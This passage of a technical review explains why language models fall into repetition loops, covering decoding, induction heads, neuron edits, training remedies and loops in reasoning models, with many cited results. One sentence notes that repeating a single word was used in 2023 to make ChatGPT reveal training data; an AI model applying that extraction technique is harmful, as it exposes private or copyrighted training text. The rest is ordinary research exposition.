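These results suggest that noise can produce a bad mode without any fault in the model, but they don't establish that noise causes the loops in long texts. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output of a fixed length was nearly always fluent, both in translation and in short stories. But their exact searches covered only outputs of up to 12 tokens, which leaves little room for a loop.

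### Why an imperfect search can beat a perfect one

Meister, Cotterell and Vieira (2020), in *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?*, offer a reason why beam search translates well even though it misses the most probable translation. They draw on the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that speakers choosing between several ways of saying the same thing prefer the one that spreads information most evenly.

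A token's information content, or surprise, is −log P. The empty translation of the Thai headline has 7.91 units of surprise in a single token, while the full sentence has 9.60 units spread over 12 tokens, or about 0.8 each. Exact search picks the text with the lowest total surprise, so it chooses the empty translation. Beam search compares partial texts at every step and tends to drop one as soon as it contains a very surprising token. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) reports that Meister and colleagues found a strong relationship, in translation tests, between BLEU and how much the surprise varied from token to token.

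The idea that good text spreads surprise evenly works badly for open-ended writing. In a loop, every token can have a probability close to 1, so the surprise is almost perfectly even. Holtzman and colleagues observed that human text is much more uneven, so a rule that rewarded evenness would favour the loop. Researchers must also decide how to measure evenness before they can test the idea on real texts, according to *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023), and some have measured it across whole documents instead of single sentences.

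### Where the most probable answer is a good one

Searching for the mode is the right policy when only an exact match counts. If there were a prize for predicting all 100 flips of the biased coin in order, the best guess would be 100 heads. Eikema and Aziz make the same point about translation, where choosing the mode gives the best expected score if a perfect match with the reference scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

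A short factual question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" has one correct answer and only a few natural ways to word it, so a single output can hold most of the probability. Yoshida and colleagues found that when LLaMA-7B's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question of this kind. In the two versions of the model with further training, the prompts whose most probable output was empty were generally more open-ended.

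Translation allows variety, but the source sentence largely indicates the translation's meaning and length, and a narrow beam search usually finds something acceptable. Eikema and Aziz tested a method that draws 30 random translations and keeps the one most similar to the others on average, rather than searching for the most probable one. Its average METEOR score on sentences from outside the training material was 28.8, compared with 28.6 for beam search. It did better for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data was scarce, and worse for German.

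In code, the language's grammar and the names already in use often leave few sensible choices for the next token. Variety also matters less than in a story, because the user needs only one working program. Small models can still fall into loops, however, as Chen and Wang's results for structured output show.

Greedy decoding is still common for such tasks. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists Google's report on its Gemini models as one example of its use.

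Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether more probable answers are more often correct. They compared eight decoding methods on mathematics, code, medical questions, general knowledge and instruction-following, using open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Across different questions, answers with higher probabilities were usually more often correct, and the link was strongest in mathematics. Much of this link may reflect how hard each question was for the model.

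Zenn and Geiping found that among several answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently better. Changing a method's settings almost always changed how probable its answers were, but when probability increased, accuracy fell about as often as it rose. They tested beam search with no more than three beams, so their results provide little evidence about wider searches.

*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) examined answers to 1,500 mathematics, science and reasoning problems and found that those with extremely low probabilities were usually wrong. Above a certain level, though, higher probability did little to improve accuracy. The paper concludes that probability works better as a minimum standard than as something to maximise. This fits the likelihood trap, in which very improbable text tends to be nonsense and very probable text tends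 to be repetitive.

### The likelihood trap in newer models

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, found similar problems in more recent models that used sampling instead of search. They took 500 Wikipedia passages (about 100,000 tokens) and checked how Qwen3-8B ranked the tokens that the human writers had chosen. The writers often used tokens that the model ranked third to twelfth, or lower. Sampling with common truncation rules mostly produced tokens from the top two. Part of that difference is expected, because truncation is meant to remove low-ranked tokens.

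The amount of repetition is harder to dismiss. Ding and colleagues had two models continue Wikipedia passages and measured what share of the two-token sequences were duplicates.

| Truncation rule | Qwen3-8B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (20 tokens) | 79.8% | 21.5% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | 80.6% | 16.6% |
| Min-p (drops tokens less than a tenth as probable as the top one) | 82.7% | 35.6% |

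Qwen3-8B repeated itself far more than LLaMA-3-8B under every rule, though the two models are the same size. Qwen3-8B had been post-trained and this version of LLaMA-3-8B had not, which may explain some of the gap. Random sampling can break up a repeated phrase only if the model leaves enough probability on other words, and that depends on how probable the phrase becomes once it is in the text.

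## Why each repetition makes the next one more likely

Once a phrase has appeared in a text, a language model usually becomes more likely to write it again, and more likely still after each repetition. This effect is called self-reinforcement. Holtzman and colleagues noticed it in individual examples, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) later measured it across thousands of sentences in *Learning to Break the Loop*.

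### Measuring the rise

Xu and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text. With greedy decoding, the model continued an article about a lunar crater by repeating the same sentence about the crater's location. In the human-written Wikipedia text, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

Loops that the model generates itself are hard to study because they often contain stray tokens or small changes, so Xu and colleagues constructed repetitive texts instead. They repeated a sentence 100 times, gave the text to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

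They summarised the results with three measures, which a short example makes clearer. The probabilities here are invented.

| Token | Probability in the first copy | Probability in the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| love | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| oranges | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| . | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Average token probability, the mean over the sentence, rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first copy, here 100%. The winner rate is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first copy and are also the model's top candidate, so greedy decoding would choose them. "Love", "oranges" and the full stop each have a probability above one half, so they must be top candidates. If another word is more probable than "I" at the start of the sentence, the winner rate is 75%.

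A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, whichever source the sentences came from. All three measures rose with almost every additional copy until they levelled off.

The random strings matter most for the frequency explanation because they show that the words a model repeats need not be common. In one string, which began "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine Magruder", the probability of "rounds" rose with each copy, much as the probability of a word in an ordinary sentence did. Nobody had written that string before, it has no grammar or meaning, and several of its words are rare. The experiment also contradicts the simplified generator that Fu and colleagues analysed, in which the probability of "oranges" after "love" is fixed. In the real model, that probability depends on how often the sentence has already appeared.

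The 90% figure exaggerates the effect for random strings because it counts any increase. A random token starts with such a low probability that it can rise a hundredfold and still be unlikely. The winner rate, a stricter test, grew faster for real sentences than for random strings. When Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher.

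This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops. It writes sentences that are probable from the start, which gain the most from repetition, and it always takes the most probable next token. Sampling tends to write less probable sentences, and it sometimes draws a token that departs from the earlier copy, so the contexts no longer match.

The measurements come from one fairly small model. The first copy of each sentence had no text before it, so some of the rise in probability for real sentences may come from having more context. Xu and colleagues later trained a model in which the probability falls with each copy, but they did not determine what inside the network produces the rise.

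### How a network copies

The best-known candidate mechanism is the induction head. A transformer has many attention heads in each layer. At every position in the text, an attention head divides a fixed total weight among the current token and the ones before it, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. An induction head puts most of its weight on the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

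*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit made of two attention heads in different layers. In "I love oranges. I love", the head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "oranges" records that "love" came before it. At the second "love", the head in the later layer uses that record to find "oranges" and raises the probability that the model will write it next.

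1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "oranges" now carries the information that "love" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, the second "love", with those records. The best match is at "oranges", so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head passes on the identity of the token at that position, which raises the logit of "oranges".
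4. If the decoding rule picks "oranges", the same steps then favour the full stop that followed it the first time.

The phrase does not need to have appeared in training for the circuit to work. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that the circuit works on patterns in the prompt, even when the prompt contains no familiar strings. This fits the results with random tokens.

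A simplified head shows why extra copies can strengthen the effect and why it levels off. Suppose that, after "I love", the head gives 20 units of attention to each earlier "oranges", 1 unit to each other token in the earlier copies and 60 units to a token that marks the start of the text. With m complete copies in the context, the share of attention that goes to "oranges" is

20m / (23m + 60)

That is 24% with one copy, 38% with two, 57% with five and 77% with twenty. It can't exceed 87%, because each new copy also adds three tokens that don't match. Real networks combine many heads with other components, so their curves may not follow this formula.

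Researchers find induction heads by feeding a model random sequences that contain repeats and measuring how much attention weight each head gives to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored at least 0.3, and some scored as high as 0.98.

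These heads are useful when a text has to repeat something. In an article about a person named Manganiello, for example, copying the name from earlier in the text is more reliable than predicting it afresh. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts earlier findings that induction heads appear abruptly early in training, and that removing them destroys most of a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads dominate the output at the expense of the other heads.

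### Two routes to the same loop

If copying heads fully explained loops, a loop should look the same inside the network however it began. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and continued them with greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations fell into a repeating cycle.

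For each loop, a second prompt contained only the repeated phrase, written twice. Both prompts led to exactly the same output, although the first was ordinary text and the second was a plain copying task.

After ordinary text, the model gave the looping phrase a high probability from its first cycle. In the copying task, the phrase's probability started much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle. Part of this gap is expected because the copying prompts lacked the surrounding text that made the phrase likely, and Mahaut and Franzon kept only the ordinary openings that led to loops.

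The attention heads also behaved differently. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two heads promoted the loop both after ordinary text and in the copying task, but after ordinary text they reached full strength only when the context held two copies. Another head strongly promoted the loop after ordinary text but worked against it in the copying task. Most heads contributed a little to the repetition after ordinary text, whereas in the copying task a few heads contributed most of it and others increasingly promoted leaving the loop.

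Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop can start by one mechanism and, after a few cycles, also trigger the copying mechanism. They measured which tokens each head favoured but did not switch heads off, so their results show what accompanies each kind of loop more clearly than what causes it. The 70-million-parameter model relied on the same two heads for both kinds of loop. Mahaut and Franzon ran the largest model at reduced precision.

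The two kinds of loop also responded differently to nucleus sampling. When the context already held several copies of a phrase, the model usually kept repeating it even at high values of p. After ordinary text, the output often still repeated itself, but the repeated phrase changed. In one example, greedy decoding looped on a download advertisement for a *Mortal Kombat* series. With the ordinary text prompt, sampling at p = 0.2 produced a loop about a different film, and sampling at p = 0.6 produced a sentence about superhero films. With the copying prompt, the model kept repeating the original advertisement even at p = 1.

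### Features and single neurons

A transformer also has layers of neurons between its attention layers, and each neuron produces one number at each position. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui compared neurons before and after a loop began and found some that became steadily more active as the repetition continued. The layers with many of these neurons only partly match the layers with many copying heads. Two layers in Gemma-2B had many of both, but the match was not strong in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B.

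A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used sparse autoencoders. These split a layer's activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They first located the layers that pushed the model most strongly towards "Jack" over "Jackson" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack". In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, these were middle layers and the final one. The researchers then strengthened the features in those layers one at a time and labelled a feature a repetition feature if the text became sufficiently repetitive.

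That procedure guarantees that strengthening a repetition feature increases repetition. Switching the features off is a more informative test, and Yao and colleagues report that it reduced repetition without harming the models' performance. Their repetition score counts single words that recur, so it also includes ordinary reuse of common words.

If such a small part of a network sustains loops, editing it should stop them. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, tested this on Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google that loop when asked for long factual lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest of the four models listed about 47, mostly correctly, and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry. With its reasoning mode off, it looped in seven of eight attempts at this prompt.

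Reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers used to choose the edit. On 96 answers from new runs, most of them to reworded prompts, the number of loops fell only from six to four, because the edit removed five loops and introduced three.

Larger edits worked better. Across all four models, the chosen edits reduced loops on new runs from 46 of 384 answers to 12. The edit to the 31-billion-parameter model involved 1,062 neurons. But for some models, the chosen edits did no better than random edits of the same size. The ranking of neurons also varied widely between loops, even from the same prompt. In the 31-billion-parameter model, two loops from one prompt shared only about a fifth of their top 100 neurons.

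Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that they have not found a universal loop circuit, which is also the more cautious reading of the neuron and feature studies in general. Changing a few components can disturb a loop, but the loop can often continue through others.

### What attention does during a loop

The sequence of events in a loop is easier to see in reasoning models. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops. Three of its seven problem types are long calculations, such as square roots to many decimal places. The other four are step-by-step puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. The prompts tell the model to write out every step.

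Duan and colleagues distinguish loops of digits from loops of statements. These are the rates for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Type | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | chat | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | reasoning, closed | 4.4% | 0.3% |

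Digit loops are common in all the open models, while statement loops occur mainly in open reasoning models. The prompts are designed to provoke failure, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. One DeepSeek model looped on 62% of LoopBench but on only 6.7% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

When a loop began, the uncertainty in the model's next-token distribution dropped almost to zero. The model's internal state at a recurring token, such as the "But" that opened each cycle, also became nearly identical across cycles.

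The text usually began to repeat its meaning before it repeated word for word. Duan and colleagues represented each sentence by the model's average internal state and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. Shortly before a statement loop, sentences with different wording kept returning to the same few clusters. The model was rephrasing the same failed attempt, often starting with "But" or "Wait". A detector based on this change caught between 64% and 76% of coming loops in the eight models tested, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead, but it also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal answers.

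Word-for-word self-reinforcement cannot explain this early stage, because the wording does not yet repeat, but it fits the next stage better. Duan and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the first few tokens of the text and on the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of copies, the copies receive more and more attention, which makes the next copy more probable.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that attention drives the loop than observing attention can, because it changes what the attention heads can use. While writing, a model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that its attention heads can reuse them. When LoopGuard detects a loop, it deletes the stored results for the repeated passage but keeps those for the opening, some recent text and a sample of the older text. On prompts designed to cause loops, this lowered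 the share of looping answers by more than 90 percentage points. The method also discards much of the ordinary context, so removing the repeated passage may not account for the whole improvement.

### When a model cannot keep repeating

Many models asked to repeat one word forever do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. Researchers first reported this in 2023, when they used it to make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data. Self-reinforcement seems to predict that the repetition would continue, because after a thousand copies of "poem", the next "poem" should be nearly certain.

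Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the failure to how models treat the first token of a text. Attention heads usually give that token a lot of weight whatever it is, so researchers call it an attention sink. To create the sink, the network must distinguish the first token from the others. In LLaMA-2, first-layer heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which sets it apart. One or two neurons in the next layer then give it an unusually large internal value, which attracts attention in later layers.

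This test fails on a long run of identical tokens. When every "poem" attends to other copies of "poem", the result is almost the same as if it attended only to itself, so the network treats the later copies as first tokens too, and they receive far too much attention. Yona and colleagues also prove that, as the number of copies grows without limit, the model's internal representation of the last copy approaches the one it would have if that token were the entire text, so the instruction at the start of the prompt gradually loses its influence.

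Triggering the effect took 450 copies for LLaMA-1, 1,000 for LLaMA-2, 1,200 for Mistral and 4,000 for Llama 3, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After only 50 copies of "as", Pythia-12B drifted into a passage about 3D printing that closely resembled a web page in its training data.

When Yona and colleagues held the responsible neuron at its normal value, the models stopped drifting in the examples tested, and scores on standard tests changed by less than two points. However, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create false first tokens in LLaMA-2.

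These results show that more copies do not always make the next copy more probable, because extreme repetition can change how the network represents the text. This may seldom matter for ordinary loops. The proof concerns a single repeated token, whereas loops usually repeat a phrase or a sentence, and most early experiments on loops stopped after 100 or 200 tokens.

A model that leaves one loop can also fall into another. In one run, LLaMA-1 stopped repeating "poem" and began a passage about the United States in the 19th century. Within a few sentences, it was repeating the same remarks about industry, population and social change.

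### Where the first copy comes from

Self-reinforcement explains well why loops persist. Once a sentence has appeared twice, each copy makes the next more probable, so greedy decoding is unlikely to leave the loop. Self-reinforcement explains much less about why the model repeats the sentence the first time.

An induction head can start copying after only a short match. If two sentences in an article begin with "The South Crater", the words that followed the phrase the first time become more likely the second time, and greedy decoding may then copy the whole sentence. Human writers, however, regularly start sentences the same way and finish them differently.

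Uncertainty may also trigger loops. The Gemma model began to repeat "Volans" about halfway through a list it could not complete, and the reasoning models Duan and colleagues tested often looped after failing to solve a problem. But uncertainty cannot be the only trigger, because the model was already confident when the natural loops Mahaut and Franzon studied began. Digit loops can start differently, when a calculation correctly produces a long run of zeros and the model keeps copying them beyond what the answer requires.

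None of these triggers explains why a model gives so much probability to copying a whole sentence, when people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Mahaut and Franzon point out that training data often contains a lot of repetition.

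## What teaches a model to repeat

Researchers disagree about what in training makes language models prone to repeating themselves. Some blame the training objective, while others blame ordinary repetition in the training text or errors the model makes while learning from it. Researchers have paired each explanation with a change to training that makes loops rarer. But a penalty on repetition should reduce repetition whatever caused it, so a successful remedy is only weak evidence about the cause.

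### The training objective

Welleck and colleagues see two flaws in maximum likelihood training. It gives no special weight to the most probable next tokens, although greedy decoding and beam search depend on them. It also does nothing to correct the errors that build up when the model continues its own text.

Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a second term to the loss at each step:

Lₜ = −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − α Σ log(1 − p(c | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

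The first term is the ordinary loss, which falls as the correct next token xₜ becomes more probable. The sum runs over a set of negative candidates c, which are tokens the model should not write at this point. Each candidate adds −log(1 − p(c)), which is close to zero when the candidate is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. The number α sets the weight of this penalty. Welleck and colleagues used every word that had already occurred in the passage, except the correct next word, as a negative candidate, so the model is not penalized for predicting a repetition that the human writer made.

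Suppose the text so far is "The ship left the harbour and sailed into the", and the human writer's next word was "bay". The model gives "bay" a probability of 0.25 and "harbour" 0.50. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. Because "harbour" has already occurred, it adds −ln(1 − 0.50), or 0.69, when α = 1. The total is about 2.08 if the other earlier words have almost no probability. If the model gave "harbour" 0.90, that word alone would add 2.30.

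This penalty still applies only to human text, so it addresses the first flaw better than the second. To address the second, Welleck and colleagues had the model read a 50-word opening and write the next 100 words by greedy decoding. They added a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each word that was part of a sequence already used in the continuation. Because generating text is slow, they used this sequence-level penalty only to fine-tune a trained model for 1,500 updates, about half of which were ordinary training.

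In their Wikipedia model, the word-by-word penalty alone cut the share of repeated four-word sequences under greedy decoding from 44% to 28%. Adding the sequence-level penalty lowered it to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72, so two models can predict human text almost equally well and still differ greatly in how much they repeat. The sequence-level penalty also cut repetition in an existing GPT-2 model from 51% to 4%.

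When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the text of the model with both penalties to the original model's text in 82% of comparisons. They preferred it to the original model's text with nucleus sampling in 59%, a lead that was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it to the nucleus-sampled text in 83%.

Xu and colleagues later found that the model trained with both penalties often wrote text that had little to do with the opening. Under nucleus sampling, only 0.08% of its four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 1.10% in human text, so the penalties had suppressed normal repetition too. Unlikelihood training also did not remove self-reinforcement. When they fed the trained model many copies of a sentence, the probability of the next copy still rose almost without interruption.

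### Training each copy to be less probable

Xu and colleagues designed their own method, DITTO, to reverse that rise. They take a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the model's input and train the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. For token l in copy n, the loss is

L = −log(1 − |p(xₙ,ₗ) − λ p\*(xₙ₋₁,ₗ)|)

Here p is the probability the model gives the token in the current copy, and p\* is the probability it gave the same token in the previous copy. Training treats p\* as a constant, so it cannot reduce the loss by raising p\*. The loss is zero when p = λp\*. With λ = 1, the target probability stays the same from copy to copy, and with λ = 0.5 it halves each time.

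In the invented example from the last section, "oranges" had a probability of 0.01 in the first copy of "I love oranges" and 0.60 in the second. With λ = 0.5, the target for the second copy is 0.005. The gap is 0.595, so the loss is −ln(1 − 0.595), or about 0.90, and training pushes the second probability down.

Xu and colleagues mixed these artificial passages equally with ordinary training for 10,000 steps. They also retrained the unlikelihood models, so the methods can be compared under the same conditions. MAUVE is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human text.

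| Training method | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, word by word | 28.3% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both penalties | 7.6% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | – | – |

DITTO left more repetition than the two unlikelihood penalties together, but its text was closer to human writing, and it was the only method that improved perplexity. Names and set phrases recur legitimately in ordinary text, while the artificial passages contain only useless copies. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on both may learn to tell the two kinds of repetition apart. Human judges preferred DITTO's greedy text to that of the model with both unlikelihood penalties in 65% of comparisons. After DITTO training, the probability of another copy in the repeated-sentence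 test fell quickly as copies accumulated.

The best penalty strength depends on the task. A λ of 0.5 worked best for continuing Wikipedia articles and 0.9 for summarising news, where the source document already limits what the model can write. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a later comparison that used a GPT-2 model, shorter openings and longer continuations, Li and colleagues found that DITTO reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences only from 32.6% to 28.3%.

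### Repetition in the training text

Li and colleagues argue that the training text is the more basic cause. They used five collections of text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, court opinions, medical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted the passages in each collection by their share of repeated two-word sequences, then cut the list into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part and tested all six on the same openings with greedy decoding.

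Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. But models trained on equally repetitive text from different fields repeated themselves to different degrees. All the models wrote text that was more repetitive than their training text. On the full Wikipedia collection, 3.6% of two-word sequences in human text were repeats, compared with 47.1% in the model's greedy output.

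Repetitive texts differ from other texts in more than their repeated phrases, as a list of sports results differs from an essay. To isolate the effect of repetition, Li and colleagues trained on the complete collections using repetition dropout, a method that finds word sequences that occur more than once in a passage and, with a set probability, hides them from the attention heads. The model must still predict every word, but often without seeing the earlier occurrence of a repeated phrase. A control model had the same number of words hidden at random. These are the results for Wikipedia text, with a hiding probability of 0.6.

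| Training method | Repeated two-word sequences | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 32.6% | 21.98 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 22.7% | 23.50 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 2.1% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.6% | 0.3% | – |

Court opinions and web pages showed the same pattern. All of these models were trained with maximum likelihood, so that objective alone does not make a model repeat heavily under greedy decoding.

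Perplexity rose by 29% when the model could not look back at repeated words, so copying must help it predict human text. To find out where copying helps, Li and colleagues examined 300 repetitions in Wikipedia passages. About half served grammar, such as articles and conjunctions, about a quarter were stock expressions like "pair of", and the rest were words tied to the article's subject. When the researchers hid the earlier occurrence from a trained model, only the subject words became noticeably less probable. Models therefore seem to learn copying mainly because articles repeat words tied to their subject, such as "battalion" in an article about a battalion.

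Li and colleagues also claim that rival explanations reduce to this one, because the remedies based on them all penalise repeated words along with other words. They tested this on ScaleGrad, which is related to unlikelihood training and discourages every word already used in a passage. It cut repeated two-word sequences from 47.1% to 12.5%. A version that acted only on words in real repetitions, 19% of the total, cut them to 17.5%.

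That result only partly supports the claim. Applied to a random 19% of words, ScaleGrad still reached 23.0%, about 70% of the full method's improvement, compared with 85% for the version aimed at repetitions. Targeting repeated words helps, but most of the improvement comes from discouraging earlier words of any kind. The test on high-inflow words gives clearer evidence. Merging only the recurring pairs was enough, whereas merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs made repetition slightly worse.

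Repetition dropout is limited evidence about the role of training data, because it interferes with attention and leaves the text unchanged. It may work by preventing the network from developing copying heads. If so, it shows that loops require copying, but not how much repetition the text must contain. The explanations based on data and on copying heads may be connected. According to Vera Zúñiga, work by Aoyama and Wilcox in 2026 shows that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text determines whether induction heads form.

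The strongest objection, though only an observational one, is that models trained on the same corpus can still behave differently, as the families trained on The Pile do. Vera Zúñiga also compared a Pythia model with a twin trained on a version of The Pile without near-duplicate documents. From random two-token starts, 46% of the original's paths and 43% of the twin's ended in a token that repeated forever. However, the twin's corpus was smaller, so it was trained on much of its text twice, and the comparison did not remove repetition cleanly.

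### Reasoning models and the limits of learning

By the early 2020s, loops seemed to be fading as models grew and developers trained them to follow instructions, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, and sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures. These are some of the loop rates at temperature 0.

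| Model | Answers with a loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

Within a family, larger models loop less. Size is not the only factor, since one of the table's two models with 32 billion parameters loops nine times as often as the other. The most informative comparison is between OpenThinker3 and QwQ, because the OpenThinker3 models are students trained to imitate QwQ's answers. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that the extra loops must come from errors in learning.

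Problem difficulty also affects looping. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and picked the 20 hardest and 20 easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, began to present it and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end.

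### When the easy step wins

Pipis and colleagues explain how a learning error becomes a loop with a small theorem. At some point in a solution, the training text takes an easy step, such as going back to restate the problem, with probability p. Otherwise it takes the correct next step. Which step is correct depends on the problem, and the model cannot tell it apart from n − 1 others that are correct in other problems. The model must therefore use one set of probabilities in all n situations, and if these are equally common its average loss is

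L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where q₀ is the probability of the easy step and qᵢ that of hard step i. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a loss of this form is smallest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm. So q₀ = p, and each qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

Suppose the teacher takes the correct step with probability 0.7 and goes back with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding from the teacher always moves forward. If the student cannot distinguish the correct step from four others, it gives each of the five a probability of 0.14 and still gives going back 0.3. Greedy decoding from the student then goes back each time it reaches this decision, which creates a loop. Three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this, because each gets about 0.23. Two would not be, because each would get 0.35.

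The student's probabilities are appropriate given what it can distinguish. It is uncertain among the hard options, so it spreads probability across them, but it has no uncertainty about the easy one. Pipis and colleagues call this effect risk aversion, though it doesn't come from a preference for safety.

Pipis and colleagues tested the theorem on an artificial puzzle. The model sees a map where a start point leads to a junction with five branches, and it must write a path to a goal at the end of one branch. In the training paths, each move goes one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the branch is hard because the model would have to trace the goal back to the junction. Under greedy decoding, a transformer with about 85 million parameters often went back and forth between start and junction until it ran out of space. It reached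 the goal in 5.5% of tests, below the 20% expected from random guessing. With shorter branches, the model learned to choose correctly and the loops disappeared. They later retrained the puzzle models after a reader found a programming error, and the main findings held.

It is less certain that the theorem applies to real text, because it concerns whole steps in an argument, while greedy decoding compares single tokens. If all five possible next steps begin with "So", their probabilities add up to 0.7 for that first token. The model would then leave the loop, at least until the token where the options diverge.

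Some evidence from real models does fit this explanation. In one contest problem, the 12 letters from A to L are paired at random, and the question is how likely the alphabetically last pair is to contain G. OpenThinker3-1.5B kept explaining that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order, without getting further. Pipis and colleagues cut the answer just before the final loop and had the model and its teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. In 50 continuations sampled at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 found at least one of the insights needed to solve the problem in 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's.

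### Returning to the same mistake

A loop can also begin where every option is easy to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each training path follows one of the five branches, chosen at random, to its end. If the goal is not there, the path returns to the start and follows another random choice. The ideal probability for each branch is 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by perhaps 0.05 either way, so greedy decoding takes the same branch, the one with the highest probability, each time it returns to the start.

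The model's errors mostly stayed the same from one visit to the next. If they had changed, it would soon have tried every branch. The top-ranked branch was identical on consecutive visits to the junction 80% of the time. Part of this persistence comes from the learned probabilities, because the second-ranked branch, which greedy decoding never writes, was also the same 60% of the time. Self-reinforcement might also contribute, since the model had just written the top-ranked branch. Greedy decoding found the goal in 44% of tests and took its most common branch almost 12 times on average.

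OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

The two mechanisms can also combine. Suppose there are ten branches, and the training paths take the correct one with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. At first the model cannot tell the branches apart. After it tries a wrong branch and comes back, it can recognise that branch from its own text, and it gives the branch the 0.125 that wrong branches have in training. The remaining 0.875 is spread over the nine unknown branches, at about 0.097 each, so the dead end it just tried is now the most probable choice.

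### Why a higher temperature leaves answers too long

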